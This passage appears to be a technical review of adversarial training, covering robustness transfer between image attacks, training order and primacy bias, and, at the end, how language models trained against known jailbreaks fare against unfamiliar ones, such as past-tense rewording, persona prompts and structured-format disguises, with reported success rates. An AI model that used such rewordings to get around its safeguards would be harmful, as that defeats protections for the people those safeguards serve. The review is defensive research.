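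Even the most heavily trained network scored more than twice as high as the undefended one, so there was no negative transfer on average here either. L2 training transferred better than L∞ training, reaching an average of 50.7 and substantially improving the score against every attack except fog. Training on L2 and L∞ together took twice the computing power but raised the average only to 50.9.

Whether robustness appears to transfer can also depend on the size of the test attack. One network trained on L2 attacks seemed to resist small warps well, but its resistance fell sharply when the warps got larger. A researcher who tested only one size could have concluded either that robustness transfers to warps or that it doesn't.

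### Natural perturbations

The clearest negative transfer in these experiments involves image damage that no attacker designed. In *Adversarial and Natural Perturbations for General Robustness*, Gulshad, Metzen and Smeulders (2020) used six kinds: random stretching, a large dot covering part of the picture, noise, a wavy distortion, faded color, and blur. They set the strength of each, and of an adversarial attack, so that it lowered a standard classifier's accuracy by 10 percentage points. They then trained classifiers on the attack and tested them on the damaged images.

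The drop was larger with adversarial training than for a standard classifier without it, which meets the definition of negative transfer. In some cases the drop doubled, for example when a dot covered part of a bird photo.

There are two reasons for caution. Adversarial training also lowered accuracy on unaltered images in four of the five datasets, so part of the loss on perturbed images may be unrelated to the perturbations. And an earlier study by Laugros and colleagues found that adversarially trained networks did about as well as standard ones on natural perturbations. Gulshad and colleagues plausibly attribute the difference to their own matching of perturbation strengths, but they didn't rerun the earlier study with matched strengths.

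In the other direction, training on any of the six natural perturbations helped against the adversarial attack, and on two datasets it recovered all of the lost accuracy. But this attack lowered a standard classifier's accuracy by only 10 points, whereas strong attacks can reduce it to zero. The result doesn't show that training on natural perturbations such as blur would protect against strong attacks.

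### When two kinds of robustness conflict

A defense might fail on a new attack because developers trained it badly, or because no classifier could resist both the old attack and the new one. Tramèr and Boneh (2019) proved in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* that the second case can happen, using a simple artificial dataset.

Each example has a label y, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and d + 1 features:

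x₀ = y with probability p₀, and −y otherwise

x₁, …, x_d each follow a normal distribution with mean yη and variance 1, where η = α/√d

The feature x₀ is large and usually matches the label. Each of the others is almost pure noise, but together they are informative. Suppose there are 10,000 of these weak features, α is 2 and p₀ is 0.95. Then η is 0.02, and their sum averages 200 for one class and −200 for the other, with a standard deviation of 100. The sign of the sum gives the right label 97.7% of the time, compared with 95% for x₀.

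An L∞ attacker can change every feature by up to 2η, or 0.04. That is enough to move the mean of each weak feature from 0.02 to −0.02, which makes these features look exactly like those of the opposite class, but it hardly affects x₀. An L1 attacker can make changes that add up to 2. That is enough to flip x₀ from +1 to −1, but it moves the sum of the weak features by at most 2, out of about 200. So a classifier that uses only x₀ resists the L∞ attacker but always fails against the L1 attacker, while one that uses only the sum resists the L1 attacker but fails against the L∞ attacker.

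Tramèr and Boneh prove that no classifier can resist both attacks, however it combines the features. Every classifier's average accuracy against the two attackers is at most 50%, which is no better than always guessing the same label.

The two attackers can produce identical-looking examples with opposite labels. If the L∞ attacker shifts the weak features of a +1 example, the result has the x₀ of a +1 example and the weak features of a −1 example. If the L1 attacker flips x₀ in a −1 example, the result has the same combination. The classifier can't tell the two apart, so whichever label it chooses will be wrong for one of them.

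To turn this into a bound, let p be the probability that the classifier answers +1 on this mixture, and q the probability that it answers +1 on the reverse mixture (the x₀ of a −1 example with the weak features of a +1 example). Its accuracy against these two attacks is then

L∞: ½ (p + 1 − q)

L1: ½ (q + 1 − p)

The classifier's accuracies against the two attacks add up to 100%, and attackers who choose their changes more cleverly can only lower that total. A classifier with 90% accuracy against one attack therefore gets at most 10% against the other.

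The dataset also shows how negative transfer could arise. Ordinary training would give most weight to the weak features, because together they are more accurate than x₀, and the resulting classifier would mostly resist the L1 attack. Training against the L∞ attack would shift the weight to x₀ and make the classifier vulnerable to the L1 attack. The same limit applies to training on the attacks in the opposite order or on both at once, so this isn't a form of imprinting.

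Tramèr and Boneh prove a similar result for L∞ attacks and small rotations or shifts. A shift can't change the value of x₀, but it can hide x₀ among the weak features by moving it to one of N positions. The average error is then at least ½ minus a term proportional to 1/√N.

### How severe is the conflict on real images?

Real images needn't behave like this dataset, and the conflict Tramèr and Boneh measured on small color photos was much milder. The figures are robust accuracy, with union accuracy in the last column:

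| Training | L∞ attack | L1 attack | Either attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| L∞ only | 71.0% | 16.4% | 16.4% |
| L1 only | 53.4% | 66.2% | 53.1% |
| Whichever attack is worse for each image | 65.7% | 62.5% | 61.1% |

Training a single network on both L1 and L∞ attacks gave a union accuracy of 61.1%, about five points below the 66.2% it could have reached if the two had not conflicted. L1 training protected well against L∞ attacks, but L∞ training gave little protection against L1 attacks.

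These figures couldn't have shown negative transfer, because a network that gets every attacked image wrong can't do any worse. The same problem affects many studies that use strong attacks. One way around it would be to measure the smallest change that fools each network, which can shrink even when accuracy is already zero.

On handwritten digits, gradient masking also made a network trained on L∞ attacks look more resistant to L2 attacks than it was. Its accuracy was 78% against L2 attacks that use gradients, but 14% against one that doesn't. When an image counted as correct only if the network classified it correctly under every attack tested, accuracy was 11.3%, compared with 8.5% for an undefended network, so protection transferred weakly at best.

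Tramèr and Boneh found the cause in the network's first layer. The L∞ attack used in training could change each pixel by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the network had learned filters that respond only to values above that limit. Most pixels in these images are black, with a value of 0, so the training attack could not activate the filters there. An L2 attack can push a few pixels past 0.3, but the filters' gradient is zero until it does, so a gradient-based search has no information about which pixels to change.

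Including the other attacks in training didn't remove this shortcut. Networks trained on L∞, L1 and L2 attacks together still used the thresholds, and the best had a union accuracy of 52.4%. Separate networks, each trained on one of the three attacks, had reached at least 71.8% accuracy against that attack.

An attacker can also combine old attacks into a new one. Tramèr and Boneh trained networks on L∞ changes and on small rotations and shifts, then attacked them with weaker versions of both at once. Accuracy fell from 65.7% to 56.0% on the color photos and from 83.8% to 62.6% on the digits.

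### A bound for unforeseen attacks

In *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks*, Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2022) derived a limit on how much worse a model can do when the attacker has more options than the developer trained for. Let S be the set of changes to an image used in training and T the set available to the attacker. They call the attacker unforeseen if T contains everything in S and more. L_S and L_T are the model's average worst-case losses under S and T.

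They split the model into a feature extractor h, which turns an image into a list of numbers, and a final classifier g. The *variation* of h is how far apart an attacker can push the features of two altered versions of the same image, averaged over images:

V(h, T) = E [ max over x₁, x₂ in T(x) of ‖h(x₁) − h(x₂)‖ ]

The bound is

L_T − L_S ≤ ρ · σ · V(h, T)

Here σ limits how fast the output of g can change as the features change, and ρ limits how fast the loss can change as that output changes. If no permitted change moves the features far, then no permitted change can raise the loss much, even one the developer didn't anticipate.

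A developer can't compute V(h, T) without knowing T, so Dai and colleagues assume that V(h, T) is at most s(V(h, S)) for some increasing function s with s(0) = 0. Reducing variation under known attacks then also lowers the limit on variation under unknown ones. They prove that such a function exists for norm-limited attacks if the features are a linear function of the image and satisfy a technical condition. For real networks, their support is empirical. They measured variation in 315 saved networks for each of two training attacks, and variation under the wider attacks always stayed below a straight line with a fairly small slope.

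The assumption can fail. If S contains only the unaltered image, every network has zero variation under S, regardless of its variation under T.

The bound suggests adding a penalty to adversarial training. For each image, training minimizes

max over x′ in S(x) of L(x′, y) + λ · max over x′, x″ in S(x) of ‖h(x′) − h(x″)‖

The first term is ordinary adversarial training. The second, the variation regularizer, penalizes features that an attacker can move, and λ sets its weight. Because the regularizer uses no information about future attacks, it is a natural candidate for continual robust training, in which a model learns to resist new attacks as they appear.

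On small color photos, a network trained on L∞ attacks with the penalty resisted both those attacks and unfamiliar warps on 18.6% of images, compared with 4.4% without it. Accuracy against larger L∞ changes rose from 28.1% to 33.7%, but accuracy against L2 attacks fell slightly, from 24.9% to 24.4%. The share of images classified correctly under every attack rose from 2.5% to 12.6%, but accuracy on unaltered images fell from 82.8% to 72.9%. The trade-off was better with L2 training, where the penalty raised accuracy against warps from 0.8% to 34.4% and lowered accuracy on unaltered images by only 3.3 points.

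The baseline throughout is adversarial training without the penalty, so the experiments show how to reduce weak transfer but don't test for negative transfer. The definition of an unforeseen attacker would also make such a test difficult. Since T includes the old attacks, an undefended model that fails on them scores close to zero however it performs on the new ones. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that the bound can be loose and may predict the actual loss poorly.

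### What later benchmarks changed

In 2023, Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues rebuilt the test suite in a revised version of *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*. The new suite has nineteen attacks, and its main score is the average accuracy against eight of them. A standard network of the kind used in the 2019 experiments scored 1.6%. L∞ training raised this to 10.0% and L2 training to 13.9%. L∞ training improved accuracy against all eight attacks, though by as little as 0.3 points for Gabor noise. This is weak evidence against negative transfer, because the undefended network's accuracy was at most 6.3% against any of the eight, which left little room for it to fall.

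The revised benchmark doesn't overturn the finding that heavy L∞ training does harm. Scores rose steadily up to a pixel change of 8, but Kaufmann and colleagues tried nothing larger for this network, and the decline in the 2019 results began above 8.

Some large networks now resist unfamiliar attacks without any adversarial training. ConvNeXt-V2-large, a network with extensive pretraining, scored 19.2% on these attacks despite getting every image wrong under a standard L∞ attack, so resisting the standard attack is clearly not necessary for resisting new ones. DINOv2, which learned from a very large set of unlabeled images, had the highest score, about 27%. Adversarial training still seems to help large networks, since a ConvNeXt-base trained on L∞ attacks scored 22.3% and a comparable network without that training scored 9.7%.

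Dai's regularizer also helped against these attacks. On a 100-class version of the benchmark, the best network with norm-based training scored 22.6%. Training against changes limited by an estimate of how different the altered image looks to a person raised this to 26.2%, and adding the regularizer raised it to 29.5%.

Kaufmann and colleagues also found that networks that did well against random versions of their attacks tended to do well on ordinary image corruptions, while results on the optimized versions looked more like results on norm-limited attacks. This difference between random and optimized attacks may be why adversarial training hurt in the natural-perturbation study but helped in this one.

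Large pretrained networks would allow a better test for negative transfer, because their accuracy is high enough for a drop to be visible. ConvNeXt-V2-large got 16.1% accuracy against an attack that overlays colored polygons, while the adversarially trained ConvNeXt-base got 2.5%. The two networks also differ in size and pretraining, so the gap can't be attributed to adversarial training. Training one large network with and without L∞ attacks, and comparing the results attack by attack, would show whether adversarial training lowers accuracy against other attacks.

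## Does the order in which attacks are learned matter?

When developers train a deployed model further on each new attack, the first attack might have a lasting effect, as in immune imprinting, or each new round of training might erase the effects of earlier rounds.

In experiments on image classifiers, the tendency to forget old attacks outweighs any advantage from learning them first, unless the developer keeps training on them. When the developer does, the model often stays best at resisting the attack it learned first. But the experiments that found this also trained the model much more on the first attack than on the others, so they can't show that the order caused the difference.

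### Updating a classifier as attacks appear

Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*, studied a defender who knows one attack at the start and discovers others over time. The defender's loss at time t counts the worst known attack on each image:

L(h, t) = E [ max over P in K(t) of ℓ(h(P(x)), y) ]

Here h is the model, K(t) is the set of attacks known at time t, and P(x) is the image x after attack P. The defender must keep this loss below δ_known, except during a grace period after each new attack appears, when a looser limit, δ_unknown, applies.

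Retraining from scratch on every known attack could take longer than the grace period. Dai and colleagues therefore use continual robust training, which starts with adversarial training on the first attack and adds a short round of fine-tuning for each new one. The simplest version fine-tunes on the new attack alone. Other versions use replay, which also trains on old attacks. One of these, MAX, runs every known attack on each image and trains on the one that raises the loss most. Another needs less computation because it picks a single known attack for each batch, favoring attacks that the model currently handles badly.

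The main experiments use CIFAR-10, a set of small color photos in ten classes. Training lasts 100 epochs (passes through the training images) for the first attack and 10 for each later one. The attacks are L2, warps, L∞ and color changes, in that order.

### What limits the gap between two attacks

Dai and colleagues also proved a bound on how unevenly one model can resist two attacks. Let h(x) be the model's logits for an image, which are the scores it computes for each class before converting them to probabilities. C₁(x) and C₂(x) are the altered images that each attack can produce. The farthest that the first attack can move the logits is

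D₁(x) = max over x′ in C₁(x) of ‖h(x′) − h(x)‖

and D₂(x) is the same for the second attack. If L₁ and L₂ are the model's average losses under the two attacks, with L₁ the larger, then for n random images, with probability at least 1 − ρ,

L₁ − L₂ ≤ M₁ · (average of D₁(x) + D₂(x) over the n images) + M₂ √( ln(2/ρ) / 2n )

M₁ limits how much the loss can change per unit change in the logits, and M₂ is the largest possible loss. Suppose the first attack can move an image's logits by at most 3 and the second by at most 2. The two altered versions then have logits at most 5 apart, so their losses differ by at most 5M₁. The last term accounts for chance in which images are sampled. It looks too small by a factor of two, because the difference between two losses can range from −M₂ to M₂, but this doesn't affect the argument. Unlike the 2022 bound for unforeseen attacks, this one doesn't require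 one attack's set of changes to contain the other's.

The theorem assumes a loss that has an upper limit and never jumps. The usual training loss has no fixed upper limit, and the error on each image jumps between 0 and 1, so the theorem is better read as motivation than as a guarantee. It also compares two attacks on the same model, whereas forgetting is a change from one model to the next. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that their theory doesn't cover forgetting.

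The bound suggests penalizing D(x) during training. For whichever attack the training is using, adversarial L2 regularization, or ALR, adds this to the loss:

λ · average over images of [ max over x′ in C(x) of ‖h(x′) − h(x)‖ ]

The variation regularizer from 2022 penalizes the distance between two altered versions of an image, while ALR penalizes the distance between an altered version and the original. For the same outputs, the variation regularizer's distance is between one and two times ALR's.

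### One classifier, four attacks

This table shows the robust accuracy of a single CIFAR-10 classifier trained without regularization or replay. Each row continues from the one above.

| Latest training | L2 | Warps | L∞ | Color |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2 | 69.70% | 2.08% | 28.41% | 44.94% |
| Warps | 45.45% | 54.50% | 6.09% | 41.98% |
| L∞ | 70.53% | 11.17% | 41.63% | 63.46% |
| Color | 66.47% | 3.93% | 29.60% | 69.03% |

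Training on warps lowered the classifier's accuracy against L2 attacks by 24 points. Training on L∞ attacks then raised L2 accuracy to slightly above where it had started, although that round included no L2 attacks. The same round reduced accuracy against warps from 54.5% to 11.17%.

The classifier regained accuracy against L2, the oldest attack, because L2 and L∞ attacks are much more like each other than like warps. If only the order of training mattered, it should have forgotten L2 more thoroughly than warps. A network that Dai and colleagues trained only on L∞ attacks reached 59.48% against L2 but 14.87% against warps. Most of the recovery therefore doesn't depend on the first round of training, though the other 11 points may.

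The lasting effect of earlier training is clearer in the second row, where the classifier still resisted L2 attacks on 45% of images after its round on warps. In a separate experiment, a network trained only on warps resisted them on about 5%, so the earlier L2 training continued to help a great deal.

### Forgetting or conflict?

Some of these losses may be unavoidable, because resisting one attack can rule out resisting another, as Tramèr and Boneh proved for an artificial dataset. Training on the attacks together shows roughly how much of a loss comes from this conflict and how much comes from forgetting.

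A network trained from scratch on both L2 and warps, using the MAX rule, reached 58.65% accuracy against L2 and 57.21% against warps. Conflict between the two attacks could therefore explain about 11 of the 24 points the classifier lost against L2, and forgetting could explain the other 13 or so. The later loss against warps was almost all forgetting, since a network trained on L2, warps and L∞ together still had 52.33% accuracy against warps.

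Dai and colleagues also argue that forgetting is separate from conflict. In a second sequence, fine-tuning on warps cut accuracy against L∞ from 51.44% to 31.14%, while they report that joint training and replay could both keep it above 40%. But in their own results, joint training that minimized the *average* loss over the two attacks reached only 30.05% against L∞. How a developer weights the attacks can evidently matter as much as whether the model is trained on them together.

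ALR reduced forgetting. With it, accuracy against L2 attacks fell by 7.6 points instead of 24 after training on warps, and accuracy against warps fell by 14 points instead of 43 after training on L∞ attacks. Even before the model had trained on any warps, adding ALR to L2 training raised accuracy against them from 2.08% to 48.23%, while accuracy on unaltered images fell by less than two points. The 48.23% figure may be too high, because the test used only a 20-step gradient attack, which gradient masking can defeat.

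Replay helped more than ALR in the long run. After all four attacks, accuracy against warps had fallen to 25.77% with ALR and fine-tuning on one attack at a time, but was 57.53% with replay using the MAX rule and no ALR.

Other researchers have found the same problem. *Dynamic Dual-level Defense Routing for Continual Adversarial Training* (2025) reports that protection against past attacks gradually weakened as training moved through a sequence of attacks. In *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization* (2025), fine-tuning against individual attacks lowered the sum of a model's robust accuracies, so the model lost more accuracy against old attacks than it gained against new ones.

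### One attack at a time or all at once

Training on attacks in sequence isn't necessarily worse than training on them together. The next table compares two CIFAR-10 networks trained with the MAX rule, one on the four attacks in sequence with replay and the other on all four together from scratch.

| Training | L2 | Warps | L∞ | Color | Average | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In sequence | 66.21% | 57.53% | 37.77% | 69.32% | 57.71% | 36.02% |
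| Together | 57.62% | 52.30% | 41.69% | 65.10% | 54.18% | 37.44% |

The sequential network did better against three of the four attacks and had a higher average accuracy. The joint network did better against L∞, which gave it the higher union accuracy. L∞ is the hardest attack for both networks, so it largely determines how many images each network classifies correctly under all four. The MAX rule probably contributed, because it trains on the worst attack for each image, and in joint training from scratch that would often have been L∞.

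The comparison isn't quite even, because the sequential network trained for 130 epochs in total and the joint network for 100. The sequential network still took less than half the computing time, since most of its epochs used only one attack.

Joint training did better than sequential training on the other two datasets. On ImageNette, a set of larger photos in ten classes, joint training had an average accuracy of 70.92% and a union accuracy of 55.31%, compared with 64.45% and 41.40% for sequential training. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, joint training had 29.78% and 18.74%, compared with 29.28% and 14.55%. The advantage of sequential training on CIFAR-10 may therefore be specific to that dataset.

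### Swapping the order

The appendix to the same paper includes a second sequence: L∞, warps, color changes, then L2. Both sequences end with the same four known attacks, so their final scores are a rough test for an order effect. These are the results with the MAX rule and replay, for two lengths of fine-tuning:

| Dataset | Epochs per later attack | Average, L2 first | Average, L∞ first | Union, L2 first | Union, L∞ first |
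|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 57.71% | 58.03% | 36.02% | 41.48% |
| CIFAR-10 | 25 | 57.69% | 57.66% | 36.87% | 41.19% |
| ImageNette | 10 | 64.45% | 69.73% | 41.40% | 54.19% |
| ImageNette | 25 | 66.64% | 70.36% | 44.76% | 53.94% |
| CIFAR-100 | 10 | 29.28% | 30.45% | 14.55% | 18.61% |
| CIFAR-100 | 25 | 29.09% | 30.43% | 14.84% | 18.64% |

Starting with L∞ gave a higher union accuracy every time, by 4 to 13 points. On CIFAR-10 the averages were nearly the same.

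Dai and colleagues don't report repeated runs of either sequence, but they seem to have trained the joint CIFAR-100 networks twice, which gives a rough idea of how much results vary between runs. The union accuracies of the paired runs differed by at most one point, so the gaps between the two sequences are probably too large to be chance.

The scores against individual attacks look even more like imprinting. On CIFAR-10 with ten epochs of fine-tuning, the network that started with L2 scored 66.21% against L2, while the network that started with L∞ scored 60.70%, even though L2 was the last attack it learned. Against L∞, the network that started with L∞ did better, scoring 44.21% to the other's 37.77%. The two differed by less than a point against warps and color changes. On CIFAR-100, each network again did better against the attack it started with, by about five points. On ImageNette, however,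 the network that started with L∞ did better against all four attacks.

However, the first attack in each sequence also got the most training. The network trained on that attack alone for 100 epochs, with a learning rate (the size of each training step) that started at 0.1. Each later attack was added in a round of ten epochs at a learning rate of 0.001. The network that started with L2 trained on L∞ only in its last two rounds, for 20 epochs that also included other attacks. Having less training on L∞ would explain its weakness against that attack just as well as the late start would. When the later rounds were longer, the gap in union accuracy shrank on all three datasets, which fits this explanation, though the gap never closed.

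The scores reported for the two finished networks also can't show whether order affects resistance to *new* attacks, because they cover only the four attacks that both networks had learned.

Dai and colleagues may already have the data for a better test. In another ImageNette experiment, they trained on every pair drawn from twelve kinds of attack, in both orders. The published grids show only how much regularization changed each score. The underlying scores would allow 66 comparisons between opposite orders, although the first attack would still have had the longer round of training.

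### Hard attacks before easy ones

Zhou and Hua (2024), in *Defense without Forgetting*, swapped the order of two closely related attacks. They call the one-step gradient attack easy and the multi-step version hard. With ordinary adversarial training on CIFAR-10 and no replay, they got these robust accuracies:

| Training | One-step attack | Multi-step attack |
|---|---|---|
| One-step, then multi-step | 34.90% | 35.21% |
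| Multi-step, then one-step | 60.24% | 17.14% |
| Both together | 49.81% | 42.56% |

Training on attacks from easy to hard left the network 15 points below joint training on the attack it had learned first, compared with 25 points for hard to easy. The 34.90% figure also appears in the results for a different sequence, so it could be a copying error, but longer sequences that included a round on unaltered images showed the same asymmetry. On handwritten digits, accuracy against the multi-step attack fell to 2.56% with the hard-to-easy order.

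CIFAR-100 is an exception. There, compared with joint training, the hard-to-easy order lowered accuracy against the multi-step attack by less than a point, while the easy-to-hard order lowered accuracy against the one-step attack by 11 points.

Zhou and Hua suggest that a network adapting to an easy attack is more prone to overfit. This fits Kurakin and colleagues' finding that one-step training on ImageNet gave almost no protection against a multi-step attack. Training on multi-step attacks, however, generally protects against one-step attacks too. So when the multi-step attack comes last, training on it also maintains the defense against the earlier one-step attack. The reverse order lacks this benefit. This order effect isn't evidence of imprinting, because it comes from the *last* attack and from uneven transfer between the two.

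Learning the one-step attack does not seem to make the multi-step attack harder to learn, although one result suggested that it did. The network that started with the one-step attack reached 35.21% against the multi-step attack, while one that started with unaltered images reached 45.52%. But a third network, which learned unaltered images, then the one-step attack, then the multi-step attack, reached 44.04%. If one-step training were the cause of the first network's low score, the third should have scored low too.

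The order made little difference once Zhou and Hua had dealt with forgetting. Their method, AIR, trains the updated network to give the same outputs as its previous version on noisy and blended copies of the new attack's images, so it doesn't need to store any old attacks. With AIR on CIFAR-10, the easy-to-hard order gave 53.39% accuracy against the one-step attack and 44.12% against the multi-step attack, while the hard-to-easy order gave 52.26% and 43.00%. Both orders did slightly better than joint training. Zhou and Hua attribute this to the earlier attack preparing the network for the later one.

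### Primacy bias

The best-known evidence that early training can harm later learning comes from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error. *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2022) defines primacy bias as a tendency to overfit early experiences in a way that damages later learning.

The effect appeared in a simulated four-legged robot learning to run. The agent collected 100 data points, trained on them 100,000 times, and then went back to normal training. After nearly a million further steps it still hadn't recovered.

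The early training might have led the agent to collect useless data, or it might have left the network unable to learn from good data. To find out which, Nikishin and colleagues took an agent that was failing because it trained too often on its data, and gave its stored experience to a newly initialized copy. The copy learned quickly and approached the best possible performance, so the problem was in the network, not the data.

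This suggested a simple fix: reset some or all of the network's layers from time to time, but keep the stored experience. On a set of Atari games, resets raised a summary score from 0.380 to 0.478. They also helped two other algorithms on simulated robots, and were most useful when the agent trained many times on each new piece of experience. A developer could do much the same with a defended model by keeping the library of attacks and retraining part of the network from scratch.

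Reinforcement learning may make the problem worse, since an agent that learns badly also collects bad data. Nikishin and colleagues expect the consequences to be much milder in supervised learning, where the data don't depend on the model. Adversarial training on images falls between the two, because the developer generates each attack against the current network. If the network's gradients are masked, the attacks will be weak and the network will presumably learn little from them.

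Primacy bias is closely related to loss of plasticity, a decline in a network's ability to learn new things. Klein, Luther and colleagues (2024), in *Plasticity Loss in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, propose a definition that covers most earlier ones:

plasticity loss = (loss on the last task after learning the earlier tasks) − (loss on the last task for a network that starts from random parameters)

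Both networks get the same training on the last task. A positive value means that the earlier tasks hurt performance on the last one. The value doesn't reflect forgetting, because its definition excludes performance on the earlier tasks. With a fixed amount of training, this is close to a test for slowed learning.

The image experiments by Dai and colleagues allow a rough version of the test on CIFAR-10. A network that had already learned three other attacks reached 67.56% against L2 after ten epochs on L2 alone, while a new network reached 69.70% after 100. For color changes, the experienced network reached 69.03% in ten epochs and a new one reached 67.48% in 100. The experienced networks did about as well with a tenth of the epochs, so learning the earlier attacks had probably helped them learn these faster. Against L∞, however, a network that had learned L2 and then warps reached 41.63%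 in ten epochs and 43.40% in 25, compared with 51.44% for a new network in 100. Lost plasticity might explain this gap, but so might the shorter training at a lower learning rate.

### Do larger networks escape primacy bias?

Harwani and Zheng (2026), in *Sequential Pretraining Favors Large Models*, tested whether primacy bias depends on the size of a network. They trained networks of each size in two ways. Some started on the target data, meaning the data on which the researchers would later test them. Others started on different data. Both then had the same second phase, made up mostly of target data. For a network with N parameters, the measure is

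Δ(N) = limit as t → ∞ of [ ℓ(other data first, t) − ℓ(target data first, t) ]

where ℓ is the loss on the target data after t training steps. If Δ stays above zero however long the second phase lasts, the early data did lasting harm.

The first experiments used small networks and simple images, such as handwritten digits. The "different data" were real images with random labels, which a network can memorize but can't learn anything general from. Narrow networks that started on random labels ended up much less accurate on the target task. The gap shrank sharply as the networks got wider and almost disappeared for the widest.

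Harwani and Zheng think that wide networks have spare units for the new task, whereas narrow ones must reuse units that the early data shaped. They compared the most active units at the end of each phase and found that the overlap generally fell as width increased, as did the gap. But when they counted only a smaller set of the most active units, the overlap rose again in the larger networks.

The comparison varies the amount of training on the target data as well as the order. The first phase had 30,000 updates and the second had 120,000, of which a quarter used random labels. Networks that started on the target data therefore had 120,000 updates on it, and the others had 90,000. A third more training would help any network that was still improving, but it would help wide networks less if they learn the task sooner, so the difference in quantity could produce the same decline with width.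 Harwani and Zheng say accuracy had leveled off by the end of the second phase. If so, the extra training matters less, and the result for small networks is reasonable evidence of primacy bias.

Their language-model experiments are less convincing. The models had 100 million, 500 million or 1 billion parameters. For the first half of training, the data was either English or one of four alternatives: code, mathematics, German or Finnish. For the second half, it was always three parts English to one part of the alternative. The models that hadn't started with English did worse on English, and here the gap persisted at every size, including the largest.

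The models that started with English saw more than twice as much of it as the others, 1.75 halves of training compared with 0.75. For the largest models, this was about 1.2 billion bytes compared with 0.5 billion. The researchers describe the training as largely sufficient for the models to converge, but a billion-parameter model trained on half a billion bytes of English would almost certainly improve with more. The gap is about what one would expect if the early data had done no harm.

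A third group that started from random parameters and went through only the second phase, as in Klein and colleagues' definition, would distinguish between the two explanations. If the models that started on code did worse on English than this group, the code must have hurt them. If they did equally well or better, the only disadvantage of starting on code was that it took the place of English.

Harwani and Zheng also propose a remedy, Exposure Therapy, which replaces 30% of all updates with examples from data that would otherwise come later in training. It reduced the gap for every combination of languages and subjects they tried. But it also increased the number of English updates by half, so the same doubt applies. In a variant where the second phase contained only the new data, it made little difference for code and mathematics, though it still helped with German and Finnish. A developer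 could use this method to prepare a model for known attacks, but not for undiscovered ones.

### Primacy against forgetting

A network can forget what it learned early in training and still be affected by it. In the image experiments by Harwani and Zheng, networks of every size had mostly forgotten the random labels by the end of training, yet the small networks still did worse on the target task. Low accuracy on an early attack therefore doesn't prove that the attack has stopped influencing the model.

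In sequences of attacks, forgetting has a much larger effect than the advantage of learning an attack first. The classifier that Dai and colleagues trained without replay lost 43 points against warps in a single round. In the runs with replay, that advantage was usually about five points and at most 13, and some or all of it may be due to the longer first round. With AIR, which also helps preserve what was learned earlier, the two orders that Zhou and Hua tried on CIFAR-10 ended up about one point apart.

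The advantage of the first attack is also clearest in the runs with replay. This makes some sense if the comparison with immunity holds, because replay substitutes for memory cells by retraining the network on old attacks in every round. A developer who uses replay to prevent forgetting may therefore also preserve whatever bias the first attack created.

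## Do language models trained on known jailbreaks resist unfamiliar ones?

Training a language model on known jailbreaks usually makes it more resistant to other jailbreaks, but some unfamiliar attacks still succeed almost as often as before. Two results from 2024 showed this uneven protection.

In *HarmBench*, Mantas Mazeika and colleagues introduced R2D2, a defense that fine-tunes a chat model on optimized suffixes and keeps re-optimizing them against the model as it learns. Suffix attacks then rarely succeeded, but attacks in which a second language model rewrites the request still succeeded about half the time.

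Later that year, Maksym Andriushchenko and Nicolas Flammarion reworded harmful requests as questions about the past. OpenAI's GPT-4o complied with 1% of the requests when they asked directly, and with 88% when they could try 20 past-tense versions of each. The extra attempts explain only a small part of the rise, because a request with a 1% chance per try would succeed about 18% of the time in 20 tries. Ordinary refusal training hadn't taught the models to resist this attack, but an older model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, learned to refuse harmful past-tense requests after it was fine-tuned on examples of them.

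Newer commercial models also resist some attacks much better than others. In *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, Luo and Han (2026) tested six models against 19 attacks, including three well-known prompts that assign the model a persona without rules. These prompts succeeded for 95 to 100% of requests on Vicuna, an older open-weight model, but for none on GPT-4o and at most 1% on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. On both newer models, plain requests with no attack succeeded more often than the persona prompts did, at 7% on GPT-4o and 5% on Claude Sonnet 4. But an attack that disguises the request inside a structured format succeeded for 98% of requests on GPT-4o and 60% on Claude Sonnet 4.

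Luo and Han suspect that safety training targeted the fixed personas. If so, these models have learned to treat the persona text itself as a warning sign. Maple and colleagues suspected the same of models that were safer under attack than without it. But Luo and Han's results can't show whether persona training made the disguises harder to resist. Testing that would require a copy of each model without the persona training, which only the companies could produce.

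### Two ways for training to fall short

Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, offer an explanation for failures like the past-tense one. They start from the same minimum around a maximum that Mądry and colleagues used for images. For a language model, the defender would like to minimize

R(θ) = E [ max over δ in Δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

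Here x is a prompt, y is a harmful response to it, and L is the loss. The attacker's change δ shifts the prompt's embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent its words inside the model, and Δ is the set of permitted shifts. E is the average over all natural-language prompts that tend to lead to harmful responses.

Developers train on a fixed list of prompts, and this can go wrong in two ways. Training can miss the most damaging slight change to a prompt on the list, or the list can omit whole kinds of prompt. Hu and colleagues argue that earlier methods handled the first problem well but neglected the second. A past-tense question is ordinary language rather than a slight distortion of a present-tense one, so a more thorough search near present-tense prompts may never find it.

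They propose filling the gap with a diffusion language model. Most language models write from left to right, but a diffusion model can fill in missing text anywhere. Given a harmful response, it can write prompts that might have led to it.

They also prove a bound on how much this substitution can matter. Let R_diff be the same average loss, but with the diffusion model's prompts in place of natural ones. Then

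|R − R_diff| ≤ 2Mε

M is the largest absolute value the loss can take. ε is the total variation distance between the diffusion model's prompts and natural prompts for the same response, averaged over harmful responses. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same set of prompts. For each response, the loss lies between −M and M, so its averages under the two prompt distributions differ by at most 2M times their total variation distance. Averaging over responses gives the bound. If M = 1 and ε = 0.05, the two risks differ by at most 0.1.

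The bound gives a reason to want a good model of prompts, but it guarantees little about security. Both risks lie between −M and M, so they can't differ by more than 2M, and the bound is useful only if ε is well below 1. Hu and colleagues don't estimate ε, which could be large for text as varied as prompts. They also train on a small sample of prompts chosen for effectiveness, whereas the theorem assumes training on the diffusion model's full range of prompts. Finally, R is an average over naturally occurring prompts, so a rare prompt that works may add little to it, even though an attacker who finds that prompt can use it every time.

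### Training on generated jailbreaks

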